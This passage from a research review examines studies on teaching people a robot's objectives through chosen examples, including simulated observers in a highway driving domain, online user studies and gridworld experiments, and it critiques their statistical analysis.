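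Lee and colleagues (2021) wrote that SCOT's examples "delicately straddle decision-making boundaries", and suggested that people need more effort to learn from more informative examples. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) gives evidence of a related problem in a much simpler task, in which 600 people learned to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length. Patil, Zhu and colleagues modeled people as classifying a new item by recalling similar examples, and computed the best 20 training lines for two versions of the model. A learner with nearly unlimited recall does equally well with lines close to the category boundary, lines far from it, or lines spaced evenly outward. For a learner who recalls only a few examples, the best set is two clumps far from the boundary. The model predicts an error rate of 24.5% for that set and 39.7%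 for the lines close to the boundary.

The participants resembled the limited learner. On 60 test lines, those who had trained on lines close to the boundary did worse than those who had trained on distant or evenly spaced lines. They even did worse than people who had trained on random lines, whose labels were sometimes misleading. Yet at the end, 97% of all participants could tell which of the two lines from the close set was longer when they saw them side by side. So people can see the difference between two examples and still learn poorly from them, because they confuse each example with its neighbors in memory.

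If a robot tries to prevent misreadings by showing only clear cases, its examples may not contain enough information. In Patil and colleagues' line experiment, people could learn roughly where the boundary was from two distant clumps because it lay halfway between them. But if the delivery robot shows only that m is at least 1 and at most 6, nobody can deduce whether it will take a four-step detour. Evenly spaced lines worked about as well as the distant clumps in the line experiment, so a teacher may be able to include harder examples as long as easier ones accompany them.

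*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) models a learner who keeps a hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then switches at random, favoring hypotheses that have done better so far. A contradiction counts for more when the hypothesis made a confident prediction, so borderline examples have less effect than clear ones. The paper's teaching algorithm, STRICT, greedily picks the examples that most reduce this learner's error. It starts with easy images and moves to harder ones, while set-cover teaching starts with hard images because it assumes a perfect learner.

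In experiments with online workers, STRICT's examples led to significantly fewer mistakes than the set-cover examples for artificial insects (780 workers) and woodpeckers (520). STRICT also did better than random examples in both tasks, though the difference for woodpeckers wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). It again had the lowest error when 300 workers sorted butterflies from moths, but Singla and colleagues don't report a significance test against the other two methods for that task.

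For rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary, STRICT is guaranteed to bring the learner's expected error below ε after at most 8 log²(2/ε) examples, which is about 72 for an error of 10%, using natural logarithms. The guarantee requires a pool with many interchangeable examples, meaning that any one hypothesis gives them all the same label. The teacher may need to show several of these, whereas a set-cover teacher would never deliberately choose two. The guarantee applies to classification, so a roboticist can't use it to decide how many trajectories to show.

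### Which alternatives the observer considers

A person can learn from a comparison only if they think of the alternative. In example B, someone who doesn't notice the way around the mud sees only a robot driving through it, and learns nothing about how far the robot would go to avoid it.

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues explain how standard IRL can overestimate or underestimate what a person learns. The software's alternatives each change one action and then continue optimally. If a person compares the robot's behavior with only some of these alternatives, counting the constraints from all of them overstates what that person learns. For example, the ten-action delivery described earlier yields one constraint on the penalty for mud and another on the reward for the delivery, but someone who wonders only why the robot went around the mud will miss the constraint on the reward.

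The software can also understate what people learn, because they tend to imagine a complete route that would make sense if the robot had different priorities. Changing one action may never produce that route. Say the robot crosses a strip of mud one square deep on an open grid, and going around would take three steps to the side and three back. If the software moves the robot one step to the side, finishing the detour would take five more extra steps, while stepping back and crossing the mud is equivalent to only four, so the robot turns back. The software therefore compares the original route with one that wastes two steps and still crosses the mud. This comparison gives no information about the mud, whereas a person who pictures the whole detour learns that m is at most 6.

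To address this, Lee and colleagues model the observer's expectations. Their program samples objectives the observer might currently think the robot has, works out the robot's route under each one, and compares these whole routes with what the robot would really do. It then selects the example that leaves the observer with the fewest objectives to choose from. In their user study, this helped on hard tests but hurt on easy ones.

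This method depends on guessing the observer's beliefs correctly. Example B is striking to someone who has learned from A that the robot avoids mud and so expects it to go around. Someone who missed A may not think of the detour, and so may miss B's lesson too. Missing one lesson therefore makes missing the next more likely, which the redundancy formula doesn't account for.

A teacher can check its guess about what people have learned by testing them along the way. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a learner model that separates the constraints a teacher expects someone to learn from a demonstration from the constraints their test answers show they have learned. The model can adapt to each person, but the user study gave everyone the same fixed sequence to stay comparable with earlier work. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve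 Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) did adapt the demonstrations as people answered, and the regret in participants' test responses was 43% lower than with a baseline method. Answering test questions can itself help people learn, though, so better-chosen examples may account for only part of that improvement.

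## Simulations with observers who infer differently from the ideal learner

A teacher who can't tell how a passenger will interpret the car's driving can still test how much that matters. Before recruiting anyone for their 2017 study, Huang and colleagues simulated several kinds of observer, chose a sequence of examples for each, and tried every sequence on every observer. They published a longer version in February 2019. In a thesis later that year, Huang also reported what happens when the teacher is wrong about how forgiving the observer is, or about which features the observer considers.

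### The driving domain

Each environment is a three-lane stretch of highway with the robot car and one other car. The robot car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge right or to drive forward. The other car's lane, distance, starting speed and later changes of speed all vary. These combinations give 21,216 environments, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Environments | The two strategies |
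|---|---|---|
| Merging: the other car is in the lane the robot car wants | 3,536 | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking: the other car is in front, in the same lane | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Tailgating: the other car is behind, in the same lane | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |
| Other: the robot car can ignore the other car | 14,144 | Merge right or drive forward, depending on the goal |

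Two thirds of the environments are in the last class, so a passenger who saw a random selection would mostly watch the car drive as if it were alone.

The objective has five features: closeness to the other car (true weight −64), acceleration (−0.1), deviation from the initial speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 candidate sets of weights at random, and every simulated observer initially considers them equally likely. Because the list was finite, the software could compute each candidate's best path in each environment beforehand, more than 21 million paths in all. Choosing the examples for an observer then took less than a minute.

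### Five observers who forgive near misses

To judge a candidate θ, a simulated observer compares the path the car took with the path that would have been best under θ. Let d be the distance between the two. There are two rules for using it:

- **Threshold elimination:** keep θ if d ≤ τ, and otherwise discard it.
- **Gradual discounting:** multiply the probability of θ by e^(−λd), which gets small but never reaches zero.

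A large τ or a small λ makes the observer more forgiving. There are also three ways to measure d:

- **By reward:** how much less the car's path earns than the best path, using θ's own weights. This describes someone who can't tell which of two paths is better when their totals are close.
- **By position:** the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the car's locations on the two paths at the same moment, averaged over time. This describes someone who can't see the difference between similar paths.
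- **By strategy:** zero if both paths follow the same strategy, and infinite if they don't. This describes someone who notices only that the car merged behind, for example, and not how closely.

The two rules and three distances give five distinct observers rather than six, because both rules keep and discard the same candidates under the distance d that is always either zero or infinite. The ideal learner is the threshold observer that measures distance by reward and has τ = 0.

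The delivery robot example shows how the rules differ. The robot takes a two-step detour around one patch of mud, and the observer considers several values for the mud penalty, m. If m is below 2, the robot should have driven through the mud, and the reward distance is 2 − m. The values of τ and λ in this example are invented.

| Candidate m | Distance d | Ideal learner | Threshold, τ = 0.6 | Gradual, λ = 1 |
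|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Discards | Discards | Multiplies by 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Discards | Keeps | Multiplies by 0.61 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | Discards | Keeps | Multiplies by 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | Keeps | Keeps | Multiplies by 1 |

Showing the same detour again helps only the gradual observer. This observer multiplies by the same factors a second time, which lowers the factor for 1.5 from 0.61 to 0.37. The threshold observer has already made every decision this example allows and needs a different example, such as the four-step detour around two patches. That detour doubles the distances, which pushes 1.5 over the threshold.

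With the reward-based measure, doubling all of a candidate's weights doubles its distance, even though the car would drive exactly as before. The position-based measure avoids this.

The gradual observer that measures by reward uses the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method for software that learns from imperfect human demonstrations. Here the formula models imprecision in the observer rather than the demonstrator. The match is exact only if each candidate's probabilities are normalized to sum to one over all possible paths, a step Huang and colleagues skipped after finding that it changed little. As λ grows without limit, this observer becomes the ideal learner.

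### Why the ideal learner gets only one example

The selection program builds the sequence greedily. At each step, it computes for each environment the probability the observer would assign to the true weights after seeing the car drive there, then adds the environment with the highest probability. It stops at ten examples or when no further example raises the probability. For a threshold observer, each step eliminates as many candidates as possible, and the resulting sequence is nearly as good as the best one of that length.

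For the ideal learner, the program stopped after one example. In the environment it picked, every rival objective has a best path at least slightly different from the car's, so the learner discards all the rivals at once. This is possible because a car can brake a little earlier or steer a little wider, so even a small change in the weights usually changes its best path. On the delivery grid, many mud penalties lead to the same route, so a single route couldn't rule out every rival.

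There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Where the features vary smoothly, a small change to the best path in any direction the car is free to move doesn't change the total reward to first order. Each independent change therefore gives an equation for the weights instead of an inequality, and four such equations fix the ratios between five weights.

This calculation does not require the difference between paths to be visible. The ideal learner rejects a rival whose path is a centimeter to the left just as firmly as one that merges on the opposite side of the other car.

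The sequences for the approximate observers had up to eight examples. The rule for setting τ and λ favored longer sequences, so this doesn't show that people need more than one example. Huang and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept the values at which the full sequence raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1 over the first example alone, and chose the one that gave the most distinct examples. They reasoned that people are teachable but imprecise, and so should benefit from several examples. That is plausible, but they assumed it before running any simulation.

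### Trying each sequence on every observer

The thesis cross-tests six observers (the ideal learner and the five approximate ones) on seven sequences, one for each observer plus a random one. The score is the probability the observer assigns to the true weights at the end of the sequence.

Each observer did best with the sequence designed for it, as intended. The approximate observers learned very little from the random sequence, but the ideal learner found the true weights from all seven sequences, including the random one. Huang and colleagues take the ideal learner's success with every sequence as a sign that it is a poor model of people, whose learning probably depends on which examples they see.

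The sequences designed for the two observers that measure by position remained the most effective when shown to other observers. This may be because paths that are far apart often differ in strategy and reward too, so a sequence that separates the candidates by position also partly helps the other observers tell them apart. For a teacher who did not know which of the five observers was watching, these sequences would be the safest choice.

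It's harder to say how bad random examples are in general. To get a typical random sequence for their later comparison with people, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences of eight environments, ranked them by how well they would teach the ideal learner, and took the median. But if the median sequence teaches the ideal learner perfectly, at least half of the 1,000 are tied for first, and we can't tell from the ranking whether the chosen sequence is typical for any other observer.

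The score is also strict. Suppose an observer narrows the list to twenty candidates that all produce almost identical driving. It gives the true weights a probability of only 5%, but it would predict the car's behavior nearly perfectly. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a passenger who learned this way would be unprepared for what the car does.

These simulations measure how sensitive a sequence is to the teacher's assumptions. They can't show which simulated observer, if any, a person resembles. Huang and colleagues' later analysis of human answers favored a hybrid that also predicts from similar examples.

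Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, ran a similar cross-test with two simulated observers. One used maximum-entropy IRL. The other, an imitation observer, inferred no objective and predicted an action from what the agent did in similar states. Lage and colleagues chose the IRL observer's examples with SCOT, the set-cover algorithm, but cut the set short or padded it with random trajectories to reach a fixed length. They tested both observers on a gridworld, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment.

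The observers generally predicted much better from examples chosen for their own way of learning, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL observer did about as well with the imitation observer's examples. In the HIV simulator, the imitation observer's policy earned nearly the right value after one of the IRL sets, even though it predicted few actions correctly. A mismatch can therefore matter just as much outside driving. With matched examples, the IRL observer was more accurate in the gridworld and the imitation observer was more accurate in the other two domains, so whether inferring an objective or copying similar cases works better depends on the task.

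### When the observer is more forgiving than the teacher assumes

In the thesis, Huang kept the same sequences but made the observers either more or less forgiving by a factor of two. The more forgiving observers, with τ doubled or λ halved, learned almost nothing from any sequence. The less forgiving ones generally learned well from the sequences for observers that measure by reward or position, but still couldn't learn from the random sequence or the ideal learner's single example.

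This last result is the simulations' clearest evidence against the minimal set. One example isn't enough even for these observers, who eliminate wrong objectives more readily than the teacher assumed, and observers who eliminate them less readily can only do worse with it.

With a thousand candidates, a factor of two in λ can decide the outcome. Suppose that after a full sequence, a gradual observer considers each of 999 rivals one ten-thousandth as likely as the truth. The truth then has a probability of 91%. Halving λ takes the square root of each ratio, so each rival becomes one hundredth as likely as the truth, and the truth's probability falls to 9%. Doubling λ instead would raise the truth's probability from 91% to almost 100%. Showing the whole sequence twice would exactly cancel the halving of λ, but it would not help a threshold observer whose τ had doubled.

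Devidze and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity for η. Given this sensitivity, the rule for setting τ and λ looks coarse, because neighboring values on the list differ by a factor of ten and even the closest one could be off by a factor of about three.

### When the observer considers different features

Someone watching a video of a car may not notice how sharply it brakes. To simulate this, Huang removed either acceleration or turning from the features the observer considers, without changing the car's objective or the examples. Such an observer can at best learn the correct trade-offs among the four remaining features, so the score became the probability it assigned to those weights.

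Teaching worked much less well. Almost no sequence taught the ideal learner, because the car often doesn't take the best path under the weights the observer should learn. If the observer ignores acceleration, the best path changes in 50% of the environments the program had selected as teaching examples, and the strategy changes in 21%. If the observer ignores turning, the figures are 50% and 14%.

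Each such example makes the ideal learner discard the right answer, so a longer sequence makes this error more likely, as it does with misread examples. If the examples were independent, the learner would keep the right answer through eight of them with a probability of only 1 in 256. The error is less likely with an observer who notices only the strategy, because the strategy changes less often, but a single change is still enough to cause it.

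Acceleration and turning have the smallest weights in the car's objective. Ignoring either one gives a teaching risk below 0.002 by Haug and colleagues' measure, though partly because the feature weighted −64 has a different scale. But even with a low teaching risk, a learner who rejects every objective that doesn't explain the path exactly can still go wrong.

When observers ignored a feature, they no longer always did best with the sequences designed for them. The sequence designed for the threshold observer that measures by position was slightly more robust than the others, especially when the observer ignored acceleration. Huang saw a resemblance to the results with people and suggested that participants may also have overlooked acceleration because they watched videos. A driving simulator that let them feel the braking might have given a different result.

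Huang also tested the reverse case, in which the car ignores acceleration or turning but the observer considers all five features. With newly chosen examples, these observers learned as well as those who considered exactly the right features. But the scoring accepted any weight on the extra feature, as long as the trade-offs among the other four were correct. An observer could therefore get full marks while wrongly believing that the car tries to avoid sharp braking. A passenger with the same belief might not expect the car to brake sharply.

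### Teachers that don't rely on one fixed guess

In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) argue against looking for one observer model that fits everybody. Their robot assigns a probability to each way a person might learn and updates these probabilities from the person's responses. In their simulations, this worked better than assuming a single way of learning. However, the simplest version of their teaching problem lets the robot see exactly what the person believes after each example. A real robot would have to infer this from evidence such as test answers.

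In their 2024 work on closed-loop teaching, Lee and colleagues used test answers in this way. They also replaced the ideal learner in their own earlier methods, because it can't cope with conflicting information, such as a wrong answer about something it has supposedly learned. In the new model, candidates that satisfy a constraint all keep their probability. The others lose probability exponentially, by a factor of

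e^(κ n · θ)

where n · θ is negative for these candidates and measures how far they are past the constraint's boundary, and κ sets how steeply the probability falls. This resembles Huang and colleagues' gradual discounting, except that the distance is between weights instead of paths.

Huang and colleagues only adjust the probabilities of a fixed list of candidates. Lee and colleagues' program also draws new candidates near the likely ones and starts over if the evidence conflicts too much. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used the same observer model. A wrong answer no longer rules out every possible objective in the model, but the teacher still has to guess κ.

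## The driving experiment: one example against larger sets

After the simulations, Huang and colleagues tested their sequences on people in an online study published in 2017. Each participant watched one sequence and then had to recognize the same car's driving in new environments.

### How the study worked

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and split them into six groups. One group saw the single example that is enough for the ideal learner. Each of the other five saw a longer sequence designed for one of the approximate observers. The examples appeared one at a time, in the order the program had picked them.

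At the end, participants had to name the two goals the car could have, merging right and driving forward. Thirty got this wrong, and Huang and colleagues excluded them for not paying attention. This left 161 people, about 27 per group. The check may have been harder for the single-example group, who had seen only one of the goals before the test began.

The test used six environments, two each for merging, braking and tailgating. The car followed a different strategy in each environment of a pair. For instance, it merged ahead of the other car in one merging environment and behind it in the other. Participants saw four possible trajectories per environment, two for each strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated from 1 to 7 how closely each trajectory matched that style. To keep the options from looking too similar, Huang and colleagues used only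 alternatives that would earn the car clearly less reward than its real trajectory.

A participant's score on each test was their confidence in the trajectory they picked, made negative if they were wrong. Scores could range from −7 to 7, but zero doesn't correspond to guessing. The table shows the average score of someone whose confidence is always 4.

| The participant… | Correct answers | Average score |
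|---|---|---|
| always recognizes the car's trajectory | 100% | 4 |
| knows the strategy and guesses between its two trajectories | 50% | 0 |
| guesses among all four | 25% | −2 |
| always expects the wrong strategy | 0% | −4 |

Every group's average was between −2.5 and 1.5, so even the most successful group was far from reliable. If its members had always given a confidence of 5, an average of 1.5 would mean 65% of their answers were right.

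Under this scoring, extra confidence lowers the average score when accuracy is below 50%, so a longer sequence that made people more confident but no more accurate could have lowered their score. Huang and colleagues report that the comparison among the approximate observers gave much the same result when they used accuracy alone, which makes this less of a worry.

The even split between strategies matters more for interpreting the results. Suppose a car merges behind in nine out of ten merging situations. A passenger who believes it always merges behind would usually be right on the road, but would expect the wrong strategy in half of the merging tests. The test therefore measures whether people know every strategy the car might use, including any it rarely uses.

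### Most longer sequences did little better than one example

The highest-scoring group saw the sequence designed for the threshold observer that measures distance by position. This group did significantly better than the single-example group (p = 0.025). If the two sequences were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 2.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% cutoff for significance. But most of the other longer sequences did not do much better than the single example.

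Huang and colleagues chose the best-scoring sequence for this comparison after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Even if all six sequences were equally good, the best of the five longer ones could easily beat the single example by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by five, the number of possible comparisons, which gives 0.125. This is somewhat too strict because all five comparisons share the single-example group and Huang and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference. If we count only differences in that direction, the corrected value is about 0.06, which is still not significant.

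They had some reason to expect this result, since the position-based sequences had been the most robust in the simulations. But their stated hypothesis was that allowing for imprecise inference would help, and they deliberately left open which approximate observer would do best. A direct test of that hypothesis would have compared all five groups, taken together, with the single-example group.

Huang and colleagues also compared the five longer sequences. The position-based sequences did best and the reward-based ones worst, though the effect of the distance measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Eliminating candidates and gradually discounting them gave similar results. Huang and colleagues suggest that people hold on to a wrong objective when it would produce driving that looks similar, whether or not the rewards are close. They also think people notice differences within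 a strategy, such as how close the car gets to the other car when merging behind it. Both ideas are plausible, but the difference they are meant to explain may be due to chance.

The statistic behind that 0.07, which they report as F(2, 163), also looks odd. The second number should be the number of participants in the analysis minus the number of cells in the design, but only 161 people passed the attention check, and this analysis leaves out the single-example group. The reason may be that the design has six cells but only five distinct observers. Counting the strategy-based group's members twice, once in each of two cells, would produce 163 if that group had eight more members than the single-example group.

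Finally, Huang and colleagues checked whether people did better after seeing more examples. The correlation between the number of examples in a sequence and the group's performance on each test was only 0.03, and they concluded that quantity seems to matter less than quality.

That conclusion rests on very few sequences. If a correlation of 0.03 came from seven independent data points, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.74 to 0.77. The sequences also differed in more than length, because Huang and colleagues designed each one for a different observer. A long sequence of poorly chosen examples could do as badly as a short one, even if adding examples to a good sequence would help.

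### Eight random examples

The alternative to choosing examples is to let passengers see whatever the car happens to encounter. To imitate this, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, and showed them the car driving in eight randomly selected environments.

They used eight examples because the longest designed sequence had eight, and because a shorter random sequence would have been at a serious disadvantage. On average, fewer than three of eight random environments come from the merging, braking and tailgating classes, the only classes in the test. About half of random eight-example sequences have no braking example, and about half have no tailgating example.

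The best designed sequence did better than the random one, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single example seemed to do worse than the random sequence, though Huang and colleagues report no test of this difference.

The groups were too small for either result to settle much. Their later analysis implies that 30 people saw the best designed sequence. With groups of 30 and 28, a study would find a significant difference less than half the time even if better examples produced a substantial gain of half a standard deviation. So the p-value of 0.23 is weak evidence both for and against the designed sequence.

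The single example appears to have done worse than the random ones, which is a problem for teaching people as if they were ideal learners. In the simulations, the ideal learner identified the true weights from either sequence. If people learned the same way, seven more examples chosen at random would give them no advantage.

The difference could have other causes, though. The random group spent more time watching the car, which may have made the test videos easier to judge. Huang and colleagues also recruited this group separately, instead of randomly assigning people to it or the earlier groups. Its average age was 33, compared with 37 in the first study.

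All 28 people also saw the same eight environments. Another random sequence might have contained more merging and braking, or none at all, and the results could have been quite different. The same is true of the designed sequences to some extent. With more participants, an experimenter could measure the effect of each sequence more precisely, but would need several sequences from each method to compare methods of choosing examples.

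### Seeing only one of two strategies

When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the answers, they noticed that people tended to do well on a test if they had seen an example of the strategy the car used in it. More surprisingly, among people who hadn't seen that strategy, those who had seen only the opposite one did worse than those who had seen neither. For example, people who had watched the car merge behind, but never ahead, tended to expect it to merge behind every time.

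To measure this, they counted the "helpful" examples for each test. Let A be the strategy the car uses in the test and B the other strategy in the same class, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of examples of each. Then

helpful examples for A = n_A if n_A is above 0, and −n_B otherwise

An example of the opposite strategy thus hurts the participant only if they haven't seen any example of the right one. The following table shows this for merging.

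| Merging examples shown | Helpful for the merge-ahead test | Helpful for the merge-behind test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ahead | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Three behind | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| One ahead, one behind | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One ahead, three behind | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If participants see only one of the strategies, the counts for the two tests cancel out, no matter how many examples they see. Adding one example of the missing strategy to three of the other raises the total from 0 to 4. By this count, the single example chosen for the ideal learner totals zero across the six tests, whichever environment it comes from, the same as showing no examples.

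Suppose someone concludes that the car always merges behind and always reports a confidence of 4. They would average 0 on the merge-behind test, where they have to guess between two trajectories, and −4 on the merge-ahead test. Their overall average would be −2, the same as if they had guessed among all four options in both tests.

The helpful count had a correlation of 0.83 with the groups' scores, compared with 0.03 for the total number of examples. The 0.83 would probably be lower with new participants, because Huang and colleagues based the definition on a pattern they had found in the data, then measured how well it fit the same data.

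The reported p-value for this correlation, 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, is also too small. It matches a calculation with 42 independent data points, one for each of seven groups on each of six tests. But they aren't independent, because each group's six averages come from the same people and the same examples. The two counts for a class are also linked, since a negative count for one strategy means a positive count for the other.

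The correlation also doesn't show which part of the definition accounts for it. Perhaps it only matters whether a participant has seen the right strategy, only the wrong one, or neither. A measure with just the values 1, −1 and 0 might then fit about as well, and further examples of a strategy would add nothing. The groups that saw only one strategy also differed from the others in the rest of their examples, so the harm observed with these sequences can't be attributed to one-sidedness itself. Testing that would require an experiment that shows people one strategy or neither while keeping everything else the same.

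Huang, Held and colleagues had already argued in a 2016 workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, that examples should cover the robot's possible strategies. They also introduced an algorithm that combined coverage with a model of imprecise inference. The abstract contains no data and may be an early account of the same experiment, so it doesn't count as independent support.

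### Adding the missing strategies

Huang and colleagues changed their selection program to cover every strategy. The new program chooses examples to maximize

P(θ\* | examples) + ν × (number of strategies shown at least once)

The first term is the probability that the modeled observer assigns to the car's true weights. The program starts with ν at 0, so it first picks the same examples as before. Once another example would hardly raise the probability, the program sets ν to 1. From then on, showing a new strategy adds 1 to the total, which no change in the probability can outweigh. The program therefore moves on to strategies it hasn't shown yet, and from the available examples picks the one most informative for the modeled observer.

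There are eight strategies, including two in the class where the car can ignore the other car, so covering them all takes at least eight examples.

The follow-up study recruited 63 new people and retained 53. One group saw the best sequence from the first study with the missing strategies added. The other saw eight random environments, one for each strategy. These two groups and the two earlier ones formed a two-by-two design. The table shows how each group compared with the original random sequence.

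| How the examples were chosen | Without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Baseline | p = 0.159 |
| For the position-based threshold observer | p = 0.23 | p = 0.049 |

The group that saw the designed sequence with coverage had the highest average of the four and was the only one to do significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.049). With groups this small, that p-value corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 1.1 standard deviations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for testing multiple hypotheses, and correcting for the three comparisons with the baseline would raise the p-value to about 0.15.

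They interpret the p-values of 0.049 and 0.159 as a sign that the observer model helps beyond coverage, since random examples with coverage didn't significantly beat the baseline. This doesn't follow, because one group can be slightly below the significance threshold and another slightly above it when they hardly differ. If the groups were of similar size and had a similar spread of scores, these p-values imply that the two coverage groups were only about 0.6 standard errors apart, which would give a p-value of around 0.56. To find out whether the model helped, they needed to compare those two groups directly.

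Their analysis of all four groups included the model as a factor, but they report only that coverage had a "marginal effect" and did not interact with the model. They therefore found no sign that coverage helps more with one way of choosing examples than with the other. In a sample this size, that isn't strong evidence that coverage helps equally with both.

The figures for the effect of coverage are inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report F(1, 107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F gives a p-value of about 0.18. The 1.82 may be a t value. When only two conditions are compared, F is the square of t, so F would be about 3.31 and the p-value would be 0.07. Huang repeats the same figures in a later version, the 2019 thesis.

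The other results don't show which figure is wrong. Under the same assumption of similar groups, the three p-values in the table imply an F of about 2.5 and a p-value near 0.12, midway between the two possibilities. Unequal groups could move this estimate in either direction. The effect of coverage isn't significant at the usual threshold whichever figure is right, and a p-value of 0.18 would be hard to call even marginal.

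The comparison between the two random sequences is the fairest test of coverage, because both had eight examples and neither used an observer model. The sequence with coverage did better here too, though not significantly. But six of its eight examples came from the three tested classes, compared with two or three in a typical random sequence. People may have benefited from seeing more interactions with the other car, regardless of whether they saw both strategies.

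The test also favored coverage. It had one environment for every strategy in the three tested classes, and the coverage sequences included at least one example of each strategy. Covering them all could help less on an ordinary drive, where some strategies might rarely come up.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the combined method also has a significant advantage over the single example, but the only p-value they give for such a comparison is 0.025, for the designed sequence without coverage. The combined sequence probably did even better, since its average was higher. Its success with new participants makes it less likely that the first group's success was pure luck, and is probably the best reason to believe that a larger, well-chosen set can teach people more than the single example did.

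### Repetition was never tested separately

The driving study doesn't test whether repetition helps people recover from a misread example, because the longer sequences used other environments and often other strategies, and gave people more practice at watching the car. Any of these differences could explain why the best longer sequences did better than the single example.

Repetition could still be useful despite the correlation of 0.03. If the helpful count is roughly right, repeating one strategy improves people's answers on one test and worsens them on its counterpart. These effects would cancel out in the average, so the number of examples would appear to have no effect even if it strongly affected each test. Repetition might then help a great deal once people have seen both strategies.

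The two coverage groups come closest to testing the effect of repeating a strategy. One group saw eight random examples, each showing a different strategy. The other saw all the examples in the designed sequence, including any that shared a strategy, plus examples the program added for the missing strategies. But the designed examples were also meant to be more informative, so a difference between the groups could not have been attributed to repetition alone. The difference also seems to have been small.

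A cleaner experiment could test only merging, with four groups. The first would see the car merge behind once, and the second would see it merge behind four times in slightly different traffic. The third would see one example each of merging behind and merging ahead, and the fourth would see two of each. If one-sided examples are the problem, the second group should do worse than the first on merging ahead. If repetition corrects misreadings, the fourth group should do better than the third on both strategies. After each example, the experimenter could also ask people to describe what the car had just done, to find out whether they misread it or understood it but drew the wrong conclusion.

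Without such groups, the study gives some support for showing every strategy but very little information about how often to show each one. When a designer has room for only a few examples, showing a second strategy seems more useful than adding another example of the first.

### Later studies

No direct replication of the driving experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Later work on driving also uses the idea that people think in terms of strategies. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Losey, 2024) builds on research suggesting that people predict each other's general type of behavior rather than exact movements. Its method uses recent human and robot trajectories to learn a small set of behavior types, such as merging in front of the human driver or staying in the lane, and estimates which type the driver expects. This is compatible with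 the coverage finding, since a driver who has no idea that the car might merge in front is unlikely to predict it. But the method is meant to let the car adjust when the driver's expectation is wrong, so it doesn't address which examples to show beforehand.

Most later experiments on teaching people a robot's objective have used gridworlds, and some vary how people are taught but keep the examples the same. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, for instance, the groups differed in the kind of test questions they answered as they learned. The paper still describes how best to teach people a robot's policy as an open question.

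The closest thing to a follow-up is a 2019 human experiment by Lage and colleagues, which did vary how the examples were chosen. They recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to either a gridworld or a simulator of HIV treatment, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. In each domain, one group saw examples selected for the simulated IRL observer, and the other saw examples selected for the simulated imitation observer. Everyone then predicted the agent's actions in states they hadn't seen.

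Unlike Huang and colleagues, they showed both groups in a domain the same number of states with the agent's actions, 24 in the gridworld and 12 in the HIV simulator, so a difference between the groups couldn't come from one seeing more. They found that people seemed to learn differently in the two domains, and that choosing examples to match how people learned improved their predictions in some cases. This supports the broader claim that a teacher needs the right model of the observer, and does so outside driving. But because both groups saw the same number of states, the experiment couldn't test whether a minimal set is too small.

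## Gridworld experiments: the most informative examples against easier ones

Huang and colleagues' single-example group saw much less driving than the others, so it may have scored low because of the example itself or because people had seen so little. Two user studies that Lee and colleagues published together in 2021 avoid this problem. In the first, one group saw the minimal set picked by SCOT, the set-cover algorithm. Two other groups saw the same number of examples, but theirs ruled out fewer objectives. An ideal learner would do best with SCOT's set, but the people who saw it had the lowest average of the three groups. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

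### Three games and a measure of difficulty

Participants in both studies learned about a robot in three grid games:

- **Delivery:** the robot earns a reward for bringing a package to its destination and pays a penalty for entering mud.
- **Two goals:** the robot can finish at either of two goals, which are worth different amounts.
- **Skateboard:** the robot heads for a single goal, and each step costs it less once it has picked up a skateboard.

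Every step carried a penalty in all three games. The robot could quit immediately, and did so when the reward wasn't worth the penalties on the way. Quitting is useful for teaching because it puts an upper limit on the reward. For example, a robot that refuses a long delivery shows that the package isn't worth that many steps.

Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the reward but not their weights. They showed the mud, skateboards and other objects as plain colored shapes, so nobody could rely on knowing that mud is unpleasant. After watching the examples for a game, participants drew the robot's path on six new maps. A path counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward.

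Two of the six maps were easy, two were medium and two were hard. Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the path's behavior equivalence class, the set of weights under which that path is optimal. For example, a two-step detour around six patches of mud in a row is optimal for any mud penalty above a third of a step, so somebody who knows only that mud is bad will probably predict it. Only penalties between 2 and 4 produce the long route that SCOT picked earlier, which goes around one patch and through another, so that route is more informative but harder to predict.

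This measure predicted test difficulty well. Across both studies, 162 people got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests (rank correlation −0.40). The measure was much worse at predicting how much people would learn from an example.

### Equal numbers of examples

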